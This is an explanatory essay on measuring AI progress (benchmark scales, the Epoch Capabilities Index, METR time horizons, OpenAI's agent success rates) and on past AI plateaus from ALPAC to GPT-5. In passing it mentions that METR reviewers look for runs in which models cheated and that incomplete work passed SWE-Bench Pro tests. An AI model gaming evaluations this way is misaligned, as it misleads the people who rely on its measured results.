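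Software that runs is also strong evidence, though weaker than a proof. When Moonshot asked K3.1 Pro to attack programs through recently disclosed flaws, its attack code either ran or failed, regardless of the baseline. A model is also less likely to have seen attacks on recent flaws in training. But most software has to do more than run. A program can start, pass its tests and still give wrong results in a case nobody tried, which is how incomplete work passed on SWE-Bench Pro.

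## What benchmark indexes and time horizons measure

How fast AI seems to improve on a benchmark depends on the scale used, even if the benchmark has no broken tasks, leaked answers or lucky runs. Suppose three successive models answer 90%, 95% and 97.5% of questions correctly. The score rises by 5 points and then 2.5, which looks like a slowdown. But the error rate halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, which looks like steady progress. The number of right answers for each wrong one rises from 9 to 19 to 39, which looks like an acceleration.

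The most useful scale depends on the purpose. If a model's accuracy rises from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%, a company that pays people to fix its mistakes saves half as much from the second improvement as from the first. A program that has to get 20 steps right in a row would succeed about 12%, 36% and 60% of the time at those accuracies if its errors are independent, so each improvement adds about 24 percentage points to its success rate.

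The same model ranks highest on all these scales. As long as a change of scale preserves order, a decline on the old scale is also a decline on the new one. But the change can make the steps between scores almost any size. For example, a quantity that grows by one unit a year goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. On the scale 2^x, it accelerates: 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. On the scale 1 − 2^(−x), it seems to approach a plateau: 50%, 75%, 88%, 94%, 97%. People can therefore test whether a measure of capability ever falls without agreeing on its scale, but they have to agree on a scale to test whether it grows at a steady pace.

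When an index averages several tasks, the choice of scale and averaging method can determine whether it shows improvement or decline. Suppose an old model scores 50% on one task and 98% on another, and its successor scores 60% and 90%. Average accuracy rises slightly, from 74% to 75%. But the error rates go from 50% and 2% to 40% and 10%, so their geometric mean (the square root of their product) doubles from 10% to 20%.

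### Lewis's argument that capability has no good scale

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, meaning a scale with equal units. Celsius is an interval scale because each extra degree is the same increase in temperature. Without such a scale, Lewis says, it isn't clear what people mean when they say that one new model was a bigger leap than another, or that progress is slowing down.

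For equal gains in a test score to represent equal progress, they would have to match equal gains in the skill tested, and those would have to match equal gains in whatever people care about. A pupil who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but not 50% better. Usefulness may not rise in proportion to skill either. An autopilot may be useless until it is almost perfect, while a system that makes a scientific breakthrough on a small share of its attempts could transform a field.

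One of Lewis's examples uses METR's time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, this 426-minute increase would exceed all previous AI progress combined. Measured in doublings, the increase is about 1.3, while going from one minute to 293 takes more than eight.

The example is a good reason not to equate minutes with capability, but a time horizon can be informative without that assumption. A prediction that AI will complete month-long software projects by 2028 will turn out right or wrong whatever the true unit of capability is. Steady growth in a time horizon is likewise a fact about task lengths, but Lewis's argument shows that we can't infer from it that AI in general is improving at the same rate, or along a curve of the same shape.

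Lewis may concede too much in accepting that a higher score usually means a better model. KataGo, the program that beat it, and the novice who beat that program cannot be ranked consistently. When systems have such different strengths, which one is more capable may depend on the task.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them, partly because of chance. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets 98% right in the long run has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a single test can't reliably distinguish it from a model that gets 99% right. Progress near the top may also appear to slow only because no score can exceed 100%. At the bottom, a model that scores zero may still be close to solving the easiest questions.

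When a benchmark no longer separates the best models, researchers usually introduce a harder one that does. Older models may never be tested on it, and many would score close to zero if they were. Tracking progress over several years therefore requires linking results from different benchmarks.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing people who have answered different questions. Its basic formula is

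chance of success = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the test item. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises with ability. The ECI treats each benchmark as one item and uses the model's score on it in place of the chance of success.

Suppose an easy test has b = 0 and a = 1, and a hard one has b = 3 and a = 2. Three models would score as follows:

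| Model | Ability (θ) | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 73% | 2% |
| Second | 3 | 95% | 50% |
| Third | 4 | 98% | 88% |

The third model gains only three points on the easy test, so it might look like a minor update there. On the hard test it gains 38 points. The hard test alone, though, would give little idea of what the first model could do.

In practice, Epoch knows only the scores and has to infer the other values from them. If a fourth model took only the hard test and scored 73%, then a(θ − b) must be 1, so its ability is 3 + 1/2 = 3.5. This places it between the second and third models, although it never took the easy test. Epoch estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and discrimination at once, using scores from about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, according to Lewis. Most models have taken only a minority of the benchmarks.

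The zero and the unit of the ECI are arbitrary. An early version gave GPT-5 a 2.7, and the current one gives it 150. A model with an ECI of 150 is therefore not 50% more capable than one with 100. Differences between scores are more meaningful, but they depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Lewis doubts this assumption, and the data give it little support, because a straight line with flat ends fits the benchmark scores about as well as the S-curve does. Each explains roughly 87% of the variation.

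The measured size of an advance also depends on the estimated discrimination. If the hard test in the example really had a = 1, the rise from 50% to 88% would need two units of ability instead of one, so the third model's advance would be twice as large. Epoch can estimate the discrimination from the data when there is enough overlap between tests, but the overlap is often small.

Changing the mix of benchmarks can also favour some models. Many newer benchmarks test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that developers have trained reasoning models in. Lewis suspects that this explains part of an apparent acceleration in 2024, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* acknowledges that the measured speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to work that is harder to check.

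The ECI is still useful for ranking models that differ widely in capability, but these objections weaken claims that depend on small differences or on the exact shape of its curve.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures AI progress in human working time instead of an arbitrary unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and the chart of its results became one of the best known in AI. The AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

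METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to attempt self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. A program checks the results. METR then uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long.

Next, METR gives the same tasks to an AI model, with six separate runs on each. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

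ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

A more capable model has a higher α, and a larger β means a model's success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. This is the same S-curve as in the ECI, except that a task's difficulty is measured by how long it takes to complete.

The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. At 50%, the log-odds of success are zero, so log₂ t = α/β. At 80%, the model succeeds four times for each failure, so the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.39/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. If β is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is two hours, the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, and the 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish horizons that strict because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

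A model with a two-hour time horizon is predicted to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The AI does not itself work for two hours, and METR says that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Human time is a useful predictor of how hard a task is for AI, but two tasks of the same length can differ enormously. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

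The people METR times also have no prior experience with each project, though they have professional skills. An employee who knows the code can be much faster. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the contractors on maintenance tasks from METR's software.

### Long tasks and estimated times

METR's first suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

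*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model had nearly saturated METR's task suite. When a model succeeds at almost every task, there are few failures from which to estimate its limit. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on this suite were unreliable.

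Many of the human times are also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR relied on an expert's estimate for the 29% of its 228 tasks that had no usable human times. These estimates are more common among the longest tasks, where the newest models' horizons lie.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's time horizons depend on its estimates of how long tasks take people. Including the uncertainty in those estimates widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the estimates as large as the usual difference between two people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

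But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the ratios between models stay the same. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon. This no longer holds if the errors grow with the length of the task, for example because METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

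According to Lewis, Opus 4.6 failed some of the short tasks, but editing the data so that it passes all of them lowers its time horizon by about 25%. The failures had flattened the fitted curve. Without them, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% success at a shorter task length. A model could therefore do better on some tasks, do no worse on any, and still get a shorter time horizon, so a small fall in this measure does not always mean that performance has fallen.

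METR could largely avoid this by giving every model's curve the same slope. With the slope fixed, an extra success can only raise a model's horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that curves with a shared slope also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures.

### Why tenfold increases are not all equal

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped this assumption and refitted METR's data for 26 models with a curve that could be steep in some places and flat in others.

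Difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model that can just manage the shorter tasks in that range can nearly manage the longer ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

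As an invented example, suppose tasks that take 3 minutes have a difficulty of 5, those that take 30 minutes 5.5, and those that take 5 hours 8.5, and that ability rises by half a unit each year. The time horizon would grow from 3 minutes to 30 minutes in one year, then take six more years to reach 5 hours. Progress would look rapid and then nearly flat, even though ability grew at a constant rate.

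The flexible curve did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy, mostly because of models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Frontier models have long passed that range, so the correction mainly affects how we interpret progress in the GPT-4 period. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond about 30 hours. If there is another flat stretch, horizons could jump from days to weeks with only a small gain in ability.

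They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, and one of their results supports METR's chart. Their direct estimates of each model's ability, once rescaled to match the chart, were almost identical to it, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability on these tasks than of the length of task that models can complete. It covers only one kind of work, so this result doesn't answer Lewis's objection about capability in general.

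### Tasks that require judgment

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations that November, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

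AI models did less well when success was a matter of judgment. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

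METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A model could presumably clear that bar without being useful to METR's staff. The grades are too few and too coarse to show whether judgment is improving as fast as programming, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

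The two kinds of task differ partly because of how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, which a program can supply for mathematics and code but not for the choice of a research question. Benchmarks need scores too, so the tasks that are easiest to measure are also the easiest to train on, and progress on them probably overstates progress on other tasks.

### How often OpenAI's agents finish real tasks

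Another way to find out what AI can do is to look at work that people actually give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examines the coding agents that the company's own researchers use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that agents completed without human help, by OpenAI's estimate:

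| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The size of the improvement also depends on the scale used. The agents' success rates rose by about the same amount in both rows, 23 and 22 percentage points. In relative terms, they rose more on the longer tasks (2.7-fold) than on the shorter ones (twofold).

Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing the code to run and serve models. If the mix of work researchers hand over changes from month to month, the overall success rate can change even if the agents don't. Researchers may also give better agents harder tasks, in which case the table understates the improvement.

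Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 46% success rate on much shorter tasks, because the agents in the table had to work without the help that an intern can ask for.

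The table also allows a rough estimate of a time horizon for real work. If METR's curve passes through the middle of each band, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16 minutes, because the October curve is flatter. These figures are very uncertain, since each month has only two data points and none is near 80%. But they show that the same results can imply rapid or slow progress, depending on how reliable an agent has to be.

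### Naam's critique of the charts

Many forecasts depend on benchmark time horizons, but the writer Ramez Naam argues that these horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he converted models' ECI scores into METR time horizons and compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, these horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's for the same models.

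Naam's conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable models available on 1 September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so that figure must be about 12 minutes. He also finds that the internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He thinks benchmarks favour tasks that are more clear-cut than real work because a program can score them.

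One of the three objections Naam records is that the ECI might not be the best measure to convert. The 26.7-hour horizon is an extrapolation rather than a METR measurement, and the ECI's units and METR's longest horizons are both uncertain. But the known errors in the horizons are much smaller than a factor of 33.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain some of the 133-fold difference, which compares the best models anywhere with the ones OpenAI used. It can't explain the 33-fold difference, because Naam matched the models in that comparison. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data, so outsiders can't check how well its models do at real work.

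The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Employees may ask an agent to do something that nobody could do from the instructions given. If 15% of the tasks in the 2-to-4-hour band were impossible, the agents' success rate on the rest would be 54% instead of 46%. The effect on an 80% horizon could be much larger, because if a quarter of even the shortest tasks were impossible, a perfect agent would succeed only 75% of the time and would have no 80% horizon. METR's tasks mostly avoid this problem because people have completed them.

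The 50% horizon is less sensitive to impossible tasks, but the difference there is also large. A working week is about 40 hours, roughly 18 times the 2.2 hours that OpenAI's October figures suggest. The comparison is loose because the models and methods differ.

Much of the difference may come from whose time METR and OpenAI are counting. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, and those researchers are ten times as fast as newcomers, a three-hour task at OpenAI would count as 30 hours on METR's scale, and Naam's factor of 33 would shrink to about three. The tenfold figure comes from METR's software and may not apply elsewhere, but any large advantage for insiders would reduce the gap.

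Agents have done better on some real projects than their measured horizons suggested. In March, months before Naam's post, Cotra pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, the jobs were exceptionally well specified, and people tend to hear about the successes. Naam is probably right that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to what an agent can do unaided in an ordinary office, but his ratios mix differences in the work with differences in how people measured it.

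METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tried to measure usefulness more directly. METR gave people eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 achieved in about 4.4 hours what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Hours saved have a true zero and equal units, and employers know what an hour is worth. But this was a pilot with a single task, and a program's running time is easy to measure, so the result is weak evidence about work that depends on judgment.

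## Plateaus and what ended them

A measure of AI capability can stop rising for several reasons, and people tend to call the result a plateau whatever the reason. The word covers four different situations:

1. **Funding falls.** Governments or investors cut their support, and fewer people work on the problem.
2. **A method runs out.** Researchers put more effort, data or computing power into one technique and get less and less in return.
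3. **A benchmark saturates.** The leading systems score near the top, so their scores can hardly rise however good they become.
4. **The frontier stands still.** The best AI available stops improving across many kinds of task.

AI as a whole has reached a plateau only when the most capable systems stop improving. One method can stop yielding gains while others improve, and funding does not measure capability. Even a plateau across the whole field disproves only the claim that AI progresses at a steady pace.

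Saturation is the easiest of the four kinds of plateau to mistake for a real slowdown. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Two years later o3 scored 93%, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5, released a few months after o3, had a time horizon 25 times as long as GPT-4's, but someone who followed only MMLU would have seen a gain of seven points and might have concluded that progress was nearly over. This kind of plateau is predictable, and it ends when researchers switch to a harder test.

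### Machine translation after the ALPAC report

In the 1950s and early 1960s the US government paid for research on translating Russian by computer. In 1966 its Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) concluded that machines were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. American research on machine translation then shrank to very little for over a decade. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in a standard textbook, quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), that the government cancelled all its funding for translation projects. This is a slight exaggeration, because the US Air Force began using a translation program called Systran in 1970.

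In the early 1960s, machine translation programs relied on dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules. This method was in trouble even before it lost its funding. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, judged the results mediocre. He thought first-rate translation would require a machine to have some primitive notion of meaning, and that this "may take some time and significant innovation".

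Around 1990, researchers at IBM had a program learn to translate from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. The program worked out statistically which words and phrases corresponded. Shannon was right that translation needed a new method, but IBM's method did not explicitly represent meaning. The mathematician Warren Weaver had come closer in 1949, when he suggested treating translation as a statistical problem, like code-breaking. His idea took four decades to put into practice because it needed much faster computers and large digital collections of translated text.

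The old method produced useful systems in the meantime. From the late 1970s, a Canadian program called METEO translated weather forecasts into French every day. This was feasible because forecasts use a small vocabulary and simple sentences.

### Neural networks after "Perceptrons"

A perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that no amount of training can enable such networks to do certain tasks.

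The best-known example has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the network should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so t cannot be negative. When only one input is 1, the total is a or b, so both must be greater than t. When both inputs are 1, the output must be 0, so a + b can be at most t. But if a and b are each greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative, so no weights can meet all these conditions.

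A network with a middle layer can do the task. One middle unit detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they had no good way to train the middle layer. Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would not produce useful results, though they called for research to check this.

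Few people did that research, because funding for neural networks soon "dwindled to almost nothing", according to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. Interest returned in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train several layers at once. Backpropagation works backwards from the network's error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Paul Werbos had already proposed training networks this way in his 1974 doctoral thesis, five years into the 17-year plateau. Slow computers explain some of the delay, and the lack of money and researchers probably explains much of the rest.

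### British AI after the Lighthill report

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill published a survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He thought the field had fallen far short of its promises, and the government used the survey to justify ending support for AI research at all but two universities. Funding came back about ten years later through the Alvey programme. The reason was foreign competition rather than a breakthrough in AI. Japan had announced in 1981 a ten-year project to build intelligent computers, and Britain didn't want to fall behind.

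Historians disagree about whether the first AI winter, often dated to the 1970s, happened everywhere. DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its AI funding, but Muehlhauser notes that the historian and AI researcher Nils Nilsson considered 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the prospect of useful applications kept overall funding up.

Technical work continued too. In 1973 an Edinburgh robot called Freddy assembled a toy car from a heap of parts. Stanford's MYCIN program roughly matched specialists in a test of choosing antibiotics, although hospitals never used it. In 1976 Carnegie Mellon University's HARPY program recognised connected speech with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, in Japan, designed a network for recognising shapes, and the convolutional networks of the 2010s have much the same structure. Researchers made this progress on particular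 problems without getting visibly closer to general intelligence. Daniel Crevier, another historian whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that the intelligent machine "seemed no closer" at the end of the 1970s than at the end of the 1960s.

### The fall of expert systems

An expert system applies rules that programmers write down after questioning specialists. One called R1 worked out the parts needed for each computer that Digital Equipment Corporation sold, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

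The method worked well for narrow, stable tasks. Elsewhere the rules became expensive to write and harder to maintain as their number grew, and systems could not respond sensibly to cases their rules did not cover. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of these systems collapsed, because ordinary workstations had become good enough and cost much less. With the method at its limits, DARPA cut its spending again, and many AI companies failed.

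Unusually, people in the field had seen this coming. The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel discussion in which Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, urged colleagues to prevent one by being more disciplined about their claims. That same year, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank told Fortune that expert systems mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques that had become practical only because computers were cheaper.

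The end of this winter is harder to date. Funding recovered gradually from the mid-1990s, but it went to other methods, and expert systems never regained their position. Many of those other methods date from the winter itself, though hardly any of them looked like the start of a boom at the time. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro at IBM built a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself, as KataGo later did in Go. It came close to the level of the best human players. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a network with a form of long-lasting memory, and Google was using it for translation two decades later.

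### Speech recognition before deep learning

Researchers score speech recognition by its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or added words as a share of the words spoken. On recorded telephone conversations, IBM's error rate fell from 43% in 1995 to about 15% in 2004. It barely changed for the next several years. Funding had not collapsed, and there was still much room to improve, since professional transcribers made errors on only about 5% of words.

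The standard speech recognition method modelled each sound as a mixture of bell curves. In 2011 a team at Microsoft replaced the bell curves with a deep neural network and trained both versions on the same 309 hours of speech. On one test set the error rate fell from 23.6% to 16.1%. The old method needed about 2,000 hours of speech to reach 17.1%. It was still improving, but each further gain took far more data, which is usually what people mean when they say that a method has run out.

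By 2017 Microsoft had reached an error rate of 5.1%, about the same as the transcribers. Extrapolating from the years 2004 to 2010 would not have predicted this. Researchers had combined neural networks with the standard method around 1990, but their computers could handle only small networks, and most of the field lost interest. The few who returned to the idea in 2009 had encouraging early results on a small test, so they saw the end of the plateau coming perhaps two years ahead.

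### GPT-4's year in the lead

The clearest recent case of the frontier standing still followed OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year. As of July 2026, the second-longest lead was that of OpenAI's o1, at a little over three months.

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead in early 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since then and that models have held it for a median of about seven weeks.

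These figures don't measure the pace of progress. Suppose the frontier rises by 12 points a year. If one company makes the whole gain in a single jump, it leads for a year. If several companies take turns moving ahead by two points, each lead lasts two months. GPT-4's long lead came partly from a single large jump. OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, seven months before its release, and other companies took until 2024 to catch up. They were improving throughout, so the field was progressing even while the record stayed flat. The Decoder also describes GPT-4 as an outlier and attributes the short leads since then partly to fiercer competition.

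It is also often unclear which model leads. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June 2026, slightly less than the 161.3 of GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released in April. Epoch's range for each model is about 158 to 170, so either could be better.

Few people expected GPT-4's lead to last indefinitely, since Google had announced in May 2023 that it was training a new model, Gemini. But by February 2024 GPT-4 had led for almost a year, which is a long time in a field with so much money. Someone who looked at the ECI then could reasonably have concluded that language models had stopped improving.

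### The disappointing models of late 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger pre-training runs were no longer producing the expected gains. Bloomberg's story, which TechCentral republished, covered three companies. OpenAI had finished the first round of training on a large model called Orion in September. According to people familiar with the matter, Orion was not as big a step up from existing models as GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5, and it did badly on kinds of coding questions it had not been trained on. The next version of Google's Gemini was falling short of the company's expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than the previous Opus, but the improvement seemed too small for its size and cost.

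Futurism's *The AGI bubble is bursting a little bit* relayed a report by The Information that some OpenAI researchers saw no improvement in certain areas, such as coding. The headline is a quote from Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face.

The reports were probably accurate about those models. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its API that July. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. Bloomberg attributed the trouble to a shortage of fresh, high-quality text and the rising cost of each training run. Both are reasons to expect a method to stop producing gains.

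Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, so the reports appeared seven months into a period of faster improvement. Epoch links the faster improvement to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and Bloomberg's story mentions the model near the end.

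Some people quoted in the story judged the situation well. Mitchell thought "different training approaches" might be needed, which is roughly what the companies went on to use. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it, were not laws of the universe. He would bet on them continuing, but he wasn't certain. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, expected models to keep improving but said the recent pace "just wasn't sustainable", though the pace on the ECI went on to nearly double.

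### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's two big releases of 2025 disappointed many people, for different reasons. GPT-4.5 was the company's largest model and very expensive to run. It wrote well but was weaker at mathematics and programming than reasoning models already on sale. This is good evidence that pre-training alone was giving smaller returns.

GPT-5 followed in August. Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had suggested that AI might be on an S-curve, called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. Epoch's scores for OpenAI's models explain much of the reaction:

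| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November version) | November 2024 | 129.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 137.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.6 |

GPT-5 scored less than three points higher than o3, but more than 20 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI had already released most of the improvement under other names, so the most attentive users, who also wrote most of the reviews, found little in GPT-5 to impress them.

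Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 gives a better idea of the trend. Epoch AI reports that the 50% time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, over about 33 months, and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, over about 29 months. Both work out to one doubling roughly every six months. Improvement continued after GPT-5, with GPT-5.5 scoring 8.6 points higher eight and a half months later, or about 12 points a year.

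OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3, both in the table, within days of each other. GPT-4.1 answers directly, while o3 reasons first and scored almost ten points higher. That gap is more than a year's progress at the pace before April 2024. The plateau in pre-training hardly shows in the scores of the best models because OpenAI had reasoning ready while pre-training was giving smaller returns.

### Marcus's case for a wall

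In March 2022 Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. He argued that scaling laws might stop holding at any time, and that they predict how well a model guesses the next word, not how well it understands. He also argued that neural networks are unreliable on unusual cases, so people can't trust them where mistakes are serious. He proposed combining them with symbolic methods, meaning programs that manipulate explicit rules and facts.

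Marcus did not say when progress would hit a wall, but he suggested that scaling might already be approaching diminishing returns. That was wrong. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later and GPT-4 four months after that, both built by scaling up the same kind of network.

His argument about reliability has held up better. KataGo, which has a blind spot for rings of stones, is the kind of system he warned about, and reasoning models still make things up. His remedy has also had some success, though in a form he did not propose. Today's models run code and use proof checkers, both of which are symbolic tools, but the network writes the symbols itself, and nobody had to build a separate system of rules into it. Unreliability also need not lead to a plateau, because a system can improve for years and still be too unreliable for some jobs.

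### Ruthenis's case, with dates

Ruthenis (2025) made a more detailed argument in *A Bear Case*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2025, a week after GPT-4.5 came out. Ruthenis expected language models to keep improving on benchmarks without becoming much more intelligent in general. In this view, models do well on problems close to ones in their training data, and people overestimate them because they don't know what that data contains. Reinforcement learning would help where a computer can easily check the answer, but the gains would not generalise much further. Models would also remain bad at keeping to a goal through a long, complicated task.

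The post is more useful than most pessimistic essays because it made predictions that can fail:

| Prediction in March 2025 | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 | Wrong about the model OpenAI released |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, will probably be beaten by the end of 2025 | Wrong, and too optimistic: the best models solved about 40% of the main set |
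| By the end of 2025, the evidence will leave little room for rival views | Wrong |
| Reports of AI making discoveries on its own will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in spirit for mathematics, though experts often guided the work |
| Language models will be useful tools in the 2030s but not autonomous engineers | Not yet due |

The prediction about GPT-5 is easiest to check on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. GPT-4.5 solved 38% of its tasks, about seven points more than GPT-4o, while GPT-5 solved 75%. However, Ruthenis was mainly thinking of a model trained with 100 times GPT-4's computation, and pointed out that OpenAI seemed to be planning something else under the name GPT-5. Epoch roughly estimates that GPT-5 used only about three times as much training computation as GPT-4, so the claim about much larger pre-training runs is still untested.

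Ruthenis also wrote that the other predictions might fail if AI solved mathematics, which *A Bear Case* considered unlikely. AI has not completely solved mathematics, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is close enough to what Ruthenis had in mind that the remaining predictions deserve less confidence than they did in 2025.

The claim that agents break down on complex software has not held up well either. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs, some of which are tens of thousands of lines long. The models work alone, sometimes for weeks. The best one scored 56%, which is far from perfect but better than one would expect if models lost track as soon as a task got complicated.

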